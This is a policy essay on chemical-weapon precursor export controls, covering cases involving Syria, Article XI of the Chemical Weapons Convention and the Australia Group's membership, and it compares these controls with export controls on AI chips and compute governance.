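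Britain began to control dimethyl phosphite in July 1985 and the other two chemicals in June 1986. Hague said that knowledge of these exports had helped prompt the tighter controls. The dates would fit a buyer who switched to a second chemical when the first became harder to get, but Hague did not give the months of the sales or draw that conclusion.

The same search turned up a 2003 sale of ventilation fans. The fans were not on any control list, but the exporter asked the government about them, as a catch-all control requires. Officials considered the sale under their licensing procedures before the fans shipped and found insufficient grounds to refuse it. Syria appears to have diverted the fans to a chemical weapons facility. The officials presumably didn't know enough about the buyer, and a longer list of chemicals would not have helped them.

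### The fluoride licences

After the sarin attack near Damascus on 21 August 2013, politicians in Germany and Britain asked what their countries had sold to Syria. Both governments had licensed sales of fluoride compounds, which have many industrial uses but are also precursors of sarin. Syria had not yet joined the Convention, which bans sales of Schedule 2 chemicals to countries outside it, but the ban did not cover these compounds because none of them is on the Convention's schedules. Licensing officials had to judge whether to allow each sale.

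The German government first reported that Germany had exported 111 tonnes of dual-use chemicals to Syria between 2002 and 2006 (Hürriyet Daily News, *Germany sold Syria chemicals with military potential*), including 93 tonnes of hydrogen fluoride (Associated Press, *Germany Supplied 'Dual-Use' Chemicals To Syria*). Less than two weeks later, the economy ministry raised the total to 360 tonnes over a longer period, 1998 to 2011, with some exports approved as late as April 2011 (Naharnet, *Germany Admits 'Dual-Use' Chemical Exports to Syria in 2011*).

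According to DW, the ministry told parliament that officials had examined all potential risks, including diversion to chemical weapons, before granting the permits. It said it had no evidence of military use and that, based on the available information, it could be assumed that private industry had used the chemicals for civilian purposes. That may well be true, but visiting the buyers would have provided stronger evidence. The government's first total had also been less than a third of its second.

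British officials had granted seven licences for exports to Syria. The business department told The Courier that five of them, issued between July 2004 and May 2010, were for sodium fluoride in quantities consistent with the stated use. The Business Secretary, Vince Cable, testified that the exporters were two firms that made materials for toothpaste (Committees on Arms Export Controls, *Oral evidence*, 2013). The committees' chair complained that officials had not referred any of the licences to ministers, even though Syria was known to hold chemical weapons.

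Britain issued the other two licences, for sodium fluoride and potassium fluoride, in January 2012, when Syria was already in a civil war. The UK government's *Statement on exports to Syria* (2013) says the exporter and the buyer had shown that the chemicals were for finishing aluminium for showers and window frames. The EU banned the sale on 17 June, but Britain did not revoke the licences until 30 July, according to The Independent's *Revealed*. Cable defended the original decision, saying there had been no grounds for refusal at the time.

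The government said that none of the 2012 consignment had reached Syria and that this showed the system worked. Members of Parliament were less sure, because Cable had earlier said that "some goods" remained to be exported, which seemed to imply that others had gone (The Independent, *Vince Cable gave 'contradictory evidence' about export of chemicals to Syria*). Hancock, a minister, later repeated that no goods had left under these licences (*Chemicals*, 2014). If he was right, new sanctions stopped the shipment after the ordinary licensing test had allowed it.

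The committees called the five earlier approvals "highly questionable" (UK Parliament, 2014). They could not publish a complete report because the government would name the exporters only if the committees heard them in private. Two of the three exporters gave evidence in private.

Neither country's fluoride sales have a proven connection to a weapon. *Exports of Dual-Use Chemicals to Syria* (Anthony, 2014) explains that an EU licensing official may approve a sale only if the risk of proliferation seems to lie within acceptable limits. A sale can turn out badly after a careful review or well after a careless one, so critics need to show what the official knew when approving it. Officials knew that the Syrian government had chemical weapons, which made even a small order for toothpaste ingredients harder to justify.

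### Isopropanol from Antwerp

Isopropanol is a common solvent and disinfectant that can also be used to make sarin. The Australia Group does not list it as a precursor, but from 2013 EU sanctions required a licence to send it to Syria at a concentration of 95 per cent or more. WorldECR's *Belgian companies prosecuted for unlicensed chemical exports to Syria* (2018) dates the rule to July 2013, and Bellingcat's *Belgium Illegally Shipped 96 Tonnes of Sarin Precursor to Syria* (2018) dates it to September. On either date, the rule was already in force when a Belgian wholesaler, AAE Chemie, began the first of 24 shipments in May 2014.

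By December 2016, AAE Chemie and two firms that handled its customs paperwork and logistics had sent 96 tonnes of isopropanol to Syria and 69 tonnes to Lebanon without the required licences. They had also sent more than 300 tonnes of other solvents. Belgian customs noticed the missing licences only once the chemicals were in Syria, according to VRT NWS's *Flemish companies exported chemicals to Syria*. Nobody had applied for a licence, so no licensing official had assessed the buyer, and customs officers had let the goods leave without checking whether they needed one.

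The companies told the Belgian magazine Knack that they had acted in good faith. They said they had sold to private firms in Syria for more than a decade and did not know that the rules had changed. They also argued that the customs service's database was out of date and that its officers had inspected every shipment to Syria without refusing any.

An Antwerp court convicted all three companies in February 2019. It fined AAE Chemie about €346,000, of which the company had to pay only €50,000 unless it offended again, according to *Belgium* (2019), a report by the law firm Duane Morris. The court gave one manager a four-month suspended sentence and another a twelve-month prison sentence.

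The offence was exporting without a licence, so the court did not need to find that anyone had made a weapon. Belgian customs said it had no indication that the isopropanol had gone into sarin and knew of no use outside the paint industry. The exports were still worrying, because the OPCW found that isopropanol had gone into the sarin that killed at least 74 people at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and the French government had evidence that the Syrian regime had been trying to buy dozens of tonnes of it since 2014. Syria had destroyed 133 tonnes of isopropanol after joining the Convention, so it would have needed more to resume production.

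According to UN trade statistics, exporters reported sending Syria about 1,280 tonnes of isopropanol and the related solvent propanol from 2014 on. Belgium's 96 tonnes were roughly 7 or 8 per cent of the total, and more than half of the total came from the United Arab Emirates and Lebanon. The sanctions had apparently ended nearly all direct sales from the EU, since Belgium was the only member state still in the figures, but they had not made isopropanol scarce in Syria.

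### Whether the controls made a difference

The best evidence supporters of precursor controls have is Iraq's admission that it ran short of precursors. The Australia Group's chair made a broader claim in 2005, writing in the anniversary booklet from Romania's National Agency for Export Controls that the group's lists had "significantly restricted opportunities" for would-be proliferators. He cited the group's growing membership as evidence of success. But governments might join to get better access to technology or improve their reputation, so the growth is weak evidence that any weapons programme slowed down.

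Iraq's admission has a weakness too, since Iraq had a motive to exaggerate its past difficulties. UNMOVIC based its history of Iraq's procurement on a declaration Iraq made in 2002, when it was trying to convince the Security Council that it had no banned weapons left. Still, Iraq's behaviour supports the admission, because it probably would not have paid chains of brokers and sent goods through neighbouring countries if it could have kept ordering them directly.

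Sceptics can reply that the programmes survived the controls. Iraq used chemical weapons for most of its war with Iran. Defeat in the 1991 Gulf War and UN inspectors finally disarmed it. When Syria gave up its declared stockpile, almost thirty years after the Australia Group first met, Britain alone took 200 tonnes of its chemicals for destruction.

Both sides may be right, because a control can make a weapon slower and more expensive to produce without preventing it. A delay is valuable if something else interrupts the program in the meantime. The 1991 war interrupted Iraq's projects to make its own precursors before they were finished. If earlier controls had not hindered its buying, Iraq might have entered that war with more and better weapons, though nobody knows how much difference the controls made. A delay would be less valuable against a government that expected decades of peace in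 which to catch up.

The known cases also overrepresent the controls' failures. A diverted shipment may become public through a trial, a leak or an inspection, while a refused one normally stays confidential. One exception, recorded in public documents, is a Flemish decision of October 2016 to refuse a licence for €1.93 million worth of dual-use chemicals bound for Syria. Even in that case, outsiders cannot tell whether the buyer wanted the chemicals for a weapon, or whether it found another seller. Counting every refusal as a weapon prevented would therefore overstate the controls' success.

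Supplier controls worked better when somebody could check the goods after delivery. From 1996 the UN ran a system for notifying inspectors in Iraq of relevant exports and imports. Until the inspectors left in 1998, they found no evidence that Iraq had tried to use its declared imports in banned programmes. UNMOVIC (2006) says the monitoring gave a high degree of confidence that nobody had diverted them. Inspectors did find several items imported outside the system, which Iraq said it had bought from local traders. Iraq accepted this monitoring only after losing a war, and few other countries would accept it.

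### A fairer test

Researchers could learn more from the dates when governments listed each chemical. Britain controlled dimethyl phosphite eleven months before trimethyl phosphite, and other countries had their own schedules. If the controls worked, a weapons programme's purchases of a chemical should have fallen after its listing, or its price and delivery time should have risen, while supplies of chemicals not yet listed continued as before. If Iraq or Syria replaced the lost supply within a few months at much the same price, that would support the sceptics. The comparison would have to include substitutes and purchases from all countries, because a fall in British sales alone might only mean that the buyer had gone elsewhere.

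UN inspectors collected Iraqi contracts, letters of credit and delivery papers, which should show what the programme paid for precursors and how long it waited for them. It would also help to know whether any production line stood idle for lack of a controlled precursor, since Iraq could have used its oil income to pay higher prices more easily than it could have managed without an ingredient.

For more recent years, the Australia Group's members could follow up a sample of their denials to see whether each buyer obtained the same goods, or a substitute, within a year or two. They could publish the totals without naming a buyer or a source. A high rate of replacement would suggest that refusals mostly moved the trade to other sellers, particularly if the delays were short. A low rate would be encouraging only if the members also checked which buyers had really been seeking weapons, since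 refusing a legitimate buyer, such as a printer, does not prevent anyone from making mustard gas.

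## Whether the Australia Group breaks the treaty's promise of free trade

The Chemical Weapons Convention promises its members both trade and protection from chemical attack. Its preamble expresses a desire to promote free trade in chemicals, and Article XI sets out rights and duties to that end. Since the negotiations, some governments have argued that the Australia Group's licensing breaks this promise when it restricts sales to countries that have joined and obeyed the Convention.

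### The wording of Article XI

Under Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention, States Parties have the right to develop, produce, acquire, transfer and use chemicals. They also undertake to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of chemicals, equipment and scientific information for permitted purposes. The full text is on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, under *Article XI Economic and Technological Development*.

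Article XI then limits how a government may treat other States Parties:

- It may not maintain restrictions on peaceful trade in the field of chemistry that are "incompatible with the obligations undertaken under this Convention", even if they come from another international agreement.
- It may not use the Convention as grounds for measures that the Convention neither provides for nor permits.
- It must review its existing rules on chemical trade and make them consistent with the Convention's object and purpose.

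Most of the disagreement is about the word "incompatible". Article XI bans restrictions on peaceful trade that are incompatible with the parties' obligations under the Convention. If it banned every restriction, the word would be unnecessary, so some restrictions must be lawful. Two of the obligations favour licensing, since Article I forbids parties to assist a weapons programme and Article VI requires them to keep toxic chemicals and precursors to permitted purposes. But Article XI also obliges them to facilitate exchange, which favours leaving trade alone.

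Governments also should not be able to justify any restriction just by citing Article I, because Article XI would then forbid almost nothing. A sensible middle position is that a restriction is compatible with the treaty if it is meant to prevent prohibited activity and goes no further than that reasonably requires. However, the treaty does not state this test, and governments would disagree about how to apply it.

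Suppose the textile printer that ordered 120 tonnes of thiodiglycol is in a State Party that nobody has accused of wrongdoing, and Belgium refuses the order because the printer can use only 12 tonnes a year. That refusal is probably compatible with Article XI. But Article XI would forbid Belgium from refusing an order for 12 tonnes to protect a Belgian textile firm, because that would restrict peaceful trade for a reason unrelated to weapons. The printer's government might not know why Belgium refused, because the Group's Guidelines do not require Belgium to give the buyer a reason.

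Each member of the Australia Group has a licensing law, and that law can be a restriction under Article XI even though the Group itself is informal. This is true whether or not other countries have a similar law.

### The objection and the Group's answers

Brockmann recounts that while diplomats were still negotiating the Convention, non-aligned states, mostly developing countries that had stayed outside the Cold War alliances, argued that Article XI would prohibit barriers to trade in chemicals. The Trench's *The Australia Group and the prevention of the re-emergence*, which introduces a collection of essays edited by the arms control researcher Jean Pascal Zanders, notes that during the 1990s and 2000s many developing countries came to see the Group's activities as incompatible with disarmament. More recently, China has led a broader campaign against supplier groups at the United Nations.

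Spelled out in full, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The Convention has its own declarations and inspections for checking whether a State Party keeps its promises.
2. A State Party in good standing is entitled to buy chemicals and equipment for peaceful purposes.
3. The members of the Australia Group, who choose one another, restrict that trade further than the Convention does.
4. Their controls therefore conflict with Article XI.

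The Group's controls go further than the Convention's. More than half of its listed precursors appear to be outside the treaty's schedules, and it also controls equipment. To defend the extra controls, the Group has to argue that the Convention permits, or even requires, them.

The objection relies too heavily on inspections. OPCW inspectors mostly visit sites that governments have declared, and a government with a secret programme will not declare it. Syria joined the Convention in 2013 and gave up the stockpile it declared, but part of its programme remained hidden for more than twelve years. In May 2026, after the government that made the declaration had fallen, the OPCW's Director-General reported a significant discovery of undeclared munitions, chemicals and equipment there, according to the Australia Group. A critic could reply that the remedy is a stronger OPCW, in which every party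 has a voice. That may be right, but it would not help an exporter who has to decide about an order this week.

A party's good standing also does not entitle every buyer on its territory to trade. A government can be honest while a company there is buying for somebody else's weapons programme. Licensing officials look at the buyer as well as the country, and they can refuse a sale without accusing the buyer's government of anything. Article XI makes its trading rights "subject to the provisions of this Convention", so they do not override the never-assist clause or Article VI.

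After a meeting in Paris, the Australia Group (1994) argued that licensing chemical exports fulfils the duty never to assist, and that a country which neglected this responsibility would be giving "tacit support" to the manufacture of weapons of mass destruction. It added that licensing is consistent with Article XI because its sole aim is to prevent help for banned activities. This argument explains why a careful government might want a licensing system, but it does not show that Article I requires the Group's particular lists. The roughly 150 States Parties outside the Group would presumably deny that they are giving tacit support to weapons manufacture.

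Members also point out that a licence requirement is not a ban and that they refuse few exports. The 2005 booklet by Romania's National Agency for Export Controls adds that licensing gives companies the confidence to sell sensitive products, since a firm that supplied a weapons programme by mistake could face severe penalties. Without a licence, a cautious firm might turn down the printer. This is plausible, although the booklet gives no figures on how many sales licensing has made possible.

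None of this fully answers the objection. Article XI covers restrictions that "restrict or impede" trade, and a licence that takes months to arrive can impede trade even if it is granted. A low overall refusal rate also does little to help a country that receives most of the refusals. These points matter only if the restriction is incompatible with the Convention, but they mean that the Group needs good reasons for each control and can't rely on the low refusal rate.

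The objectors have a better case about equipment than about chemicals. Article VI does not mention reactors or pumps, so the Group has to rely on the never-assist clause to control them. Article XI, however, expressly names equipment among the things that parties should exchange.

Critics can also object to the wording of the Guidelines. In the 2005 text, the Group promises not to impede trade that "could not contribute" to chemical or biological weapons activities. Article XI protects trade according to its purpose, so it covers thiodiglycol that a printer will use for dyes. The Group's promise doesn't cover that sale, because thiodiglycol could always contribute to a weapons programme. The same text lets each government restrict exports "for other reasons of public policy consistent with its treaty obligations". The reference to treaty obligations should keep this power within Article XI,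 but a government that already suspects the Group of protecting its members' industries will probably pay more attention to the words "other reasons of public policy".

### The promise of August 1992

The Group's members knew about the objection before the Convention was finished. On 6 August 1992, the day before the negotiators expected to end their work, Paul O'Sullivan, the Australian president of the Conference on Disarmament, read out a statement in Geneva for the 22 countries then in the Group. He said it was meant to ease concerns about export controls that delegates had raised in the debate on Article XI. The official record is in the Conference's *Rapport de la Conférence du désarmement* (1992).

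The 22 countries promised to respect Article XI fully. They also promised to review their controls on chemicals and equipment in light of how the Convention was implemented, "with the aim of removing such measures for the benefit of States Parties" that fully complied with it. *The Australia Group and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a September 1993 editorial, gives this English wording.

The editorial treated the statement as a commitment the Group now had to keep. It called the Group a stop-gap and said that if the Convention created enough confidence that no party was seeking chemical weapons, surveillance would be enough and measures that inhibited peaceful trade would be unnecessary. It also described the Group's membership as a serious political liability. None of the 25 member countries at the time was in Africa, and only one each was in Asia, Eastern Europe and Latin America, so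 even a fully compliant country might see the Group's controls as discriminatory.

In December 1992, four months after the statement, the Australia Group's members agreed that the Group had a "continuing and important role" (Australia Group, 1993). In June 1993 they consolidated their control lists and appealed to all other countries to adopt similar controls. At the end of 1994 they reaffirmed the 1992 statement and said they were making their national rules consistent with the Convention. Neither meeting's public statement mentions removing a control for anyone's benefit.

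The Convention had no States Parties to benefit until it entered into force in 1997. But the Australia Group's precursor list has nearly doubled since the early 1990s, and it applies to exports to States Parties as well as to other countries. Exporting governments treat membership in the Convention as only one of several factors in licensing, and each decides which countries deserve a faster procedure.

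The members did not strictly break their word, because they promised only a review aimed at lifting controls on countries in full compliance, and they left themselves to judge which countries those were. They could also argue that Syria's hidden stocks show that lifting the controls automatically would have been unwise. Still, a delegate who heard the 1992 statement could reasonably have expected controls on compliant countries to shrink over the next thirty years, but the control lists have grown.

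### Votes at the United Nations

In 2004, Resolution 1540 required every state to have export controls, which made it harder to argue that export licensing was illegitimate in itself. Brockmann writes that the arguments became more muted for a time, though they persisted in meetings about the biological treaty, whose Article X makes a similar promise of peaceful exchange. The remaining complaint was that a small group of countries writes rules that others have to live with.

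China revived that complaint in the UN General Assembly with three non-binding resolutions on "peaceful uses" of technology, adopted in December 2021, 2022 and 2024. Many states understood them as accusing all the supplier groups, not just the Australia Group, of infringing other countries' right to benefit from science and technology. Brockmann attributes their wide support to developing countries' older grievances over matters such as unilateral sanctions and particular licence refusals. He also sees the rivalry between China and the United States behind the resolutions. A vote in favour was therefore not necessarily a judgment on the Australia Group or on Article XI.

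Some of the individual votes are more revealing:

| Country | Relation to the Australia Group | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Member | Abstained | Abstained | Against |
| India | Member since 2018 | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Chile | Announced in 2022 that it intended to adhere | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Kazakhstan | Adherent since 2015 | In favour | In favour | In favour |

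No member of the Group voted for any of the three resolutions, but Kazakhstan, the Group's only formal adherent until 2025, voted for all of them. A government can evidently find the controls useful and still object to how the supplier groups treat outsiders.

India, a founder of the Non-Aligned Movement, is now a member of the Australia Group. Membership gave it a vote on the Group's lists and access to other members' denial notices. It has neither opposed nor supported China's resolutions. Membership may have softened India's view, or India may have joined because its view had already changed. Nobody knows how it would have voted from outside the Group.

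### Who can get in

A country that wants to join the Group first sends an expression of interest, and the members decide whether to let it apply. Under the published criteria, it must then be a party in good standing to both the chemical and the biological treaties, run an effective export control system, be willing to enforce penalties, and manufacture, export or tranship goods on the lists. The members decide by consensus whether to admit it, so any one of them can keep it out.

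A country that only imports controlled chemicals therefore cannot become a member, however good its record is. It can adopt the Guidelines as an adherent, but adherents have no vote, and adherence does not lead automatically to membership. Brockmann reports that some governments may see adherence as second-class membership, and that others think they gain little from it beyond what the treaties already require. South Korea, Türkiye, Mexico, India and much of Eastern Europe have joined the Group since 1993, but it still has no African member.

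Brockmann wants the Group to set out clearly what adherents receive. The Group promises them only "a broader range of information", although Kazakhstan has also received briefings and offers of help. He also wants the Group to seek a better regional balance, at least among adherents, and eventually to invite emerging economies with mature export controls into a process that could lead to membership. He recommends that it publish more guidance, since it offers little beyond a handbook to its lists, and report more regularly on its activities.

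These are sensible proposals, but under most of them outsiders would learn more and gain little influence. An importing country would understand the lists better but still have no vote on them and no way to challenge a refusal. In June 2026, members agreed to increase their outreach and repeated their offer to help any state carry out its treaty obligations, but they announced no change to the membership rules.

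### What would count as good faith

The dispute suggests that countries accept suppliers' controls more readily when they also get access to the goods and a say in the rules. The evidence is weak, since governments that join a supplier group probably sympathise with it already. But the Group's members seem to have recognised this in 1992, when they responded to concerns about Article XI by promising easier trade. Countries that import AI chips would probably ask for much the same.

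Suppliers have been fairly open about the proof they want from an importing country. The 1992 statement made full compliance with the Convention the condition for lifting controls. The Australia Group has since added that importers of sensitive goods need their own export controls, so that suppliers can be confident nobody will re-export the goods to a weapons programme. A country that joined the Convention but could not stop a dealer from exporting precursors would not meet this standard.

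Members would probably best convince the critics by doing what they said in 1992 and dropping the licence requirement for at least some chemicals and some compliant parties. A smaller step would be to tell the importing government, in confidence, why they refused an export and give it a chance to answer. Suppliers would resist this where the reason came from a secret source, but many doubts, such as whether a plant can use the quantity it has ordered, do not depend on secret information.

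Belgium could tell the printer's government that 120 tonnes looked far too much for one factory. That government could then show that the order was for several factories, or offer to let Belgian officials visit after delivery to check how much solvent was left. If it did neither, Belgium would have a better reason to refuse, and the printer's government would find it harder to claim that the refusal was about trade.

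## How AI chips differ from precursor chemicals as things to control

Belgian officials can question an order for 120 tonnes of thiodiglycol because a printing works needs only a limited amount. They would find it harder to judge how many AI chips a data centre company needs. In other ways, chips are easier to control than precursor chemicals, because very few companies can make advanced chips, each chip can be individually identified, and engineers may be able to make chips report their location.

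### The argument from earlier weapons

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, compare AI chips with chemical precursors and with fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a nuclear bomb. The authors are an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. They cite the Australia Group as a precedent, along with the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which does similar work for nuclear goods. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

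1. Building a dangerous AI system takes a great deal of compute.
2. Compute comes from physical chips that few companies can make, so governments can count the chips and decide who gets them.
3. Governments have controlled the critical inputs to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons before, and this has helped to make disasters with such weapons rare.
4. Supplier states can therefore limit who builds dangerous AI by controlling chips.

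The controls mainly target "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. To restrain great powers, the proposal relies on the threat that rivals would sabotage a dangerous AI project.

Precursor controls raised Iraq's costs but did not stop it from expanding its chemical arsenal, so their history only partly supports the third premise. Hendrycks and colleagues also don't separate the effect of export controls from other reasons such disasters have been rare, such as treaties, deterrence and the difficulty of making the weapons.

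The paper proposes that governments treat advanced chips as they treat enriched uranium, but uranium and chemical precursors call for different policies. Few buyers have a legitimate use for bomb-grade uranium, so a supplier can refuse almost everyone, whereas thousands of firms need industrial solvents, so the Australia Group's members license nearly all sales and look for suspicious ones. The chip trade is more like the solvent trade, since most buyers want to run ordinary commercial services.

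### Comparing the goods

The table compares thiodiglycol with an AI chip such as Nvidia's H100.

| Property | Thiodiglycol | AI chip | Effect on control of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durability | A factory uses it up | Works for years | Mostly hinders |
| Suppliers | Many chemical firms, some outside the Australia Group | A few designers and factories | Helps, for now |
| Substitutes | Other precursors and other poisons | Older or weaker chips in larger numbers, and better software | Hinders |
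| Tracing a unit | Drums have labels, but the liquid is all alike | Each chip has its own identity | Helps |
| Use at a distance | The buyer needs it at the plant | A customer abroad can rent it | Hinders, unless the owner checks customers |
| Type and quantity as clues to purpose | Often revealing | Show what a buyer could do, but seldom what it will do | Hinders |
| Amount needed | Chemistry sets a minimum | Falls as training methods improve | Hinders |
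| Checks after delivery | Somebody has to visit | The chip may be able to help | Could help |

In several of these respects, a chip is more like a reactor vessel than a drum of solvent. Chips and reactor vessels are both durable tools that an honest owner can later put to another use. The Australia Group controls reactors as well as precursors, so the analogy with the Group still holds, but its equipment list is a better comparison than its precursor list.

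The record of controls on equipment, including the case of Libya's plant at Rabta, is discouraging. After export controls blocked its purchases, Iraq's biological programme took most of its equipment from other facilities in the country. A government that wanted more compute could likewise take chips from its own universities and companies without placing an order with an exporter.

### What a thousand chips can do in five years

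An H100 running at 40 per cent of its top speed of about 990 trillion operations a second does about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. A training run of 10²⁴ operations, far smaller than the largest runs of 2023, takes about 29,000 chip-days, which could be 1,000 chips for 29 days or 16 chips for five years.

This calculation is only an illustration, since experts have not agreed on a size at which a model becomes dangerous. It also ignores breakdowns, and 16 chips might not have enough memory to train such a model efficiently.

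After the 29-day run, the buyer would still have the 1,000 chips and could repeat the run some 60 times in five years. To repeat a batch of mustard gas 60 times, a weapons programme would need fresh thiodiglycol for every batch. Van Anraat supplied Iraq in twenty shipments, and officials could have stopped any of them. If an official wrongly licenses 1,000 chips, the buyer may not apply for another licence until the chips are out of date.

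Durability does help inspectors in one way, because they can still count chips three years after delivery. Once a factory has used its solvent, inspectors depend largely on records to find out where it went. Hendrycks and colleagues propose compliance visits and tamper-evident cameras. They also want officials to verify that owners have destroyed the chips they declare obsolete rather than resold them.

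Now suppose that better training methods produce an equally capable model with a tenth of the arithmetic.

| | Run of 10²⁴ FLOP | Same result with 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-days | About 29,000 | About 2,900 |
| Time on 1,000 chips | 29 days | 3 days |
| Time on 100 chips | 10 months | 29 days |
| Time on 16 chips | 5 years | 6 months |
| Runs on 1,000 chips in five years | About 60 | About 600 |

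The 1,000 chips that an official approved now provide enough compute for ten times as many runs, without any further sale. The smallest buyers benefit too, because a run on 16 chips that would have taken five years, too long to be practical, now takes six months. Satellite images would probably not reveal 16 H100s, which draw only about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car, and would fit in an ordinary office. Hendrycks and colleagues say that inspectors could easily find undeclared data centres in such images, which may be true of very large ones.

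### How fast the amount needed falls

Estimates of how long a tenfold gain would take vary widely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a rate of about threefold a year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need about 1,000 in 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress from models' capabilities, training compute and release dates. For the most efficient models, it gives a central rate of about ninefold a year, with estimates from threefold to fortyfold. A tenfold gain takes about 25 months at threefold a year, 13 months at ninefold and less than eight months at fortyfold.

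Even at the slowest of these rates, someone with 16 chips could wait 25 months for the tenfold improvement, train for six, and have the model in a little over two and a half years. That is about half the time it would take if they started at once with the old method. By contrast, a chemist who waited two years would still need nearly as much thiodiglycol for each tonne of mustard gas.

However, the averages may overstate how much small buyers gain from this progress. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual improvements from small models and measured how much extra compute the models needed to reach the same performance. Together, the improvements they tested made training less than ten times more efficient.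 Including others from the literature, the total gain at small scale was less than a hundredfold.

Most of the missing gain seems to depend on the size of the training run. The largest part came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over the older design grew with compute, so smaller developers benefited less. If progress at small scale was under a hundredfold in eleven years, a tenfold gain took at least five and a half years on average, which is much less alarming for a chip seller.

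These experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the results for large runs are extrapolations. Gundlach and colleagues found slow progress at a scale far below 10²⁴ FLOP. Their work suggests that the amount of computation needed may fall more slowly once it is already small, but it offers little reassurance about the first tenfold gain.

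The number of chips needed for a particular AI ability, such as guiding an amateur through the construction of a biological weapon, falls each year. This is a serious problem for governments that want to use chip controls to keep such an ability out of reach. It is less serious if they fear a rival with the most capable AI in the world, because that rival will need ever more chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that the compute used for the most advanced systems has doubled about every six months.

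Terrorists would presumably be satisfied with one particular ability. This is a problem for Hendrycks and colleagues, because chip controls would become ineffective soonest against the danger they most want to address. They support their first premise with a correlation of over 95 per cent between training compute and performance on standard tests. That is good evidence that more compute produces better models, but it does not establish how much compute any one ability requires.

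A group can also avoid most of the compute by starting with somebody else's model. Developers publish the weights of some models, the numbers that make them up, for anyone to download. Fine-tuning, a short course of further training, typically needs less than 1 per cent of the original compute, according to research that Ansari cites. For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, that would be less than 300 chip-days, or under three weeks on 16 H100s. A developer can also use a large model to train a smaller one, a method called distillation.

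Model weights can be downloaded, a problem that precursor controls do not face because chemical weapons are physical goods. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this and propose protecting weights separately. They would also have states agree not to release the weights of models with expert-level knowledge of viruses. Their argument for chip controls therefore depends on a second set of controls, on information, which would be harder to enforce at a border.

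Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) similarly points out that export controls did not stop the Chinese company DeepSeek from releasing a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors, although the controls seem to limit Chinese companies' compute. DeepSeek's success shows that skilled engineers can partly make up for missing chips. A small group without such engineers might not manage it.

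### Chips in many places, and chips for rent

A weapons programme can split an order for solvent among several sellers, but it eventually has to bring the chemicals together at a plant. The chips in an ordinary large AI training run also sit in one building, because thousands of them constantly exchange results over very fast connections. But newer methods let groups of chips work separately for longer and exchange results less often, so developers can increasingly split a run among several sites.

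Ansari reports that start-ups have used these methods to train models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. The groups of chips that trained one of these models, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Researchers don't yet know whether such methods can work for the most advanced models, which are far larger.

If they can, a developer could disguise a big run as many smaller ones. Ansari cites a calculation by the research organisation RAND about BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train. In theory, its developers could have disguised the training as 58 separate runs of 10²² FLOP. By the arithmetic above, each run would take ten H100s about a month, so a licensing officer would see what looked like 58 small customers.

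A developer also doesn't need to own any chips. Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs* distinguishes smuggling from remote access, in which Chinese companies rent chips in data centres outside China and import nothing. A rule that applies only when goods cross a border does not cover remote access. The US Commerce Department issued an interim rule on remote access in November 2026, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

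Rental may nevertheless be easier to control than a sale, if the owner of the chips cooperates. A chemical company can't take back chemicals that a customer has already used, but a cloud company can close a customer's account the same day. It also knows who is paying, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. Ansari rates both account suspension and the use of billing records as possible with existing technology. But a customer can evade these controls by moving to a company in another country, or by spreading the work over several companies that don't compare records.

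Cloud companies could also look for signs of training in how chips draw power and exchange data. Software has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against users who try to disguise their work. Even without deception, false alarms can outnumber correct detections when undeclared training is rare. Suppose 10 jobs in 1,000 are undeclared training runs and the software is wrong about 5 per cent of them and 5 per cent of the other jobs. It would flag nine or ten of the real runs and about 50 innocent jobs. Inspectors could probably check 60 jobs, but they would still have to find out what each model was for.

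### Few factories and numbered chips

The clearest advantage of chips over chemicals is that they have few suppliers. Ansari counts fewer than two dozen factories worldwide in 2023 that could make fairly advanced processors, and only three companies, TSMC, Samsung and Intel, that could make the most advanced ones. By contrast, more than 200 foreign suppliers sold Iraq major items for its weapons programmes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) regards compute as a convenient point of control because its supply is concentrated and large numbers of chips are easy to detect and count. But it warns that some chips are already untracked and that better algorithms may reduce the number needed.

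The advantage may not last. Iraq began projects to make its own precursors after 1988, and China is investing heavily in its own chip industry. Replacing foreign suppliers should take longer for chips, because an advanced chip is much harder to make than a precursor. Ansari expects the concentration of manufacturing to provide leverage until about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones. The controls themselves could shorten that period, since a country that can't buy chips has more reason to learn to make them.

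Buyers can also use weaker chips. Nvidia's older A100 performs roughly a third as many operations a second as the H100, so about 3,200 A100s could do the work of 1,000 H100s, though they would need more electricity and engineering. Almost any processor can do some of the arithmetic for AI, whereas the wrong precursor may be useless to a chemist. Controls on the best chips therefore mainly raise the cost of compute.

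Each chip can have a lifelong identity, whereas two drums of pure thiodiglycol are indistinguishable once someone removes the labels. Nvidia fuses secret keys into every H100 at the factory, and governments could keep a register of chips and their owners from manufacture to destruction. Ansari considers such a register achievable in the near term, without fundamental research.

Even Nvidia currently loses track of many of its chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a US Senate committee in December 2026 that the company sells chips to computer makers, which build them into larger systems and sell those to data centres and cloud companies. Nvidia requires its direct customers to obey export controls, but he said it has very little visibility further down the supply chain.

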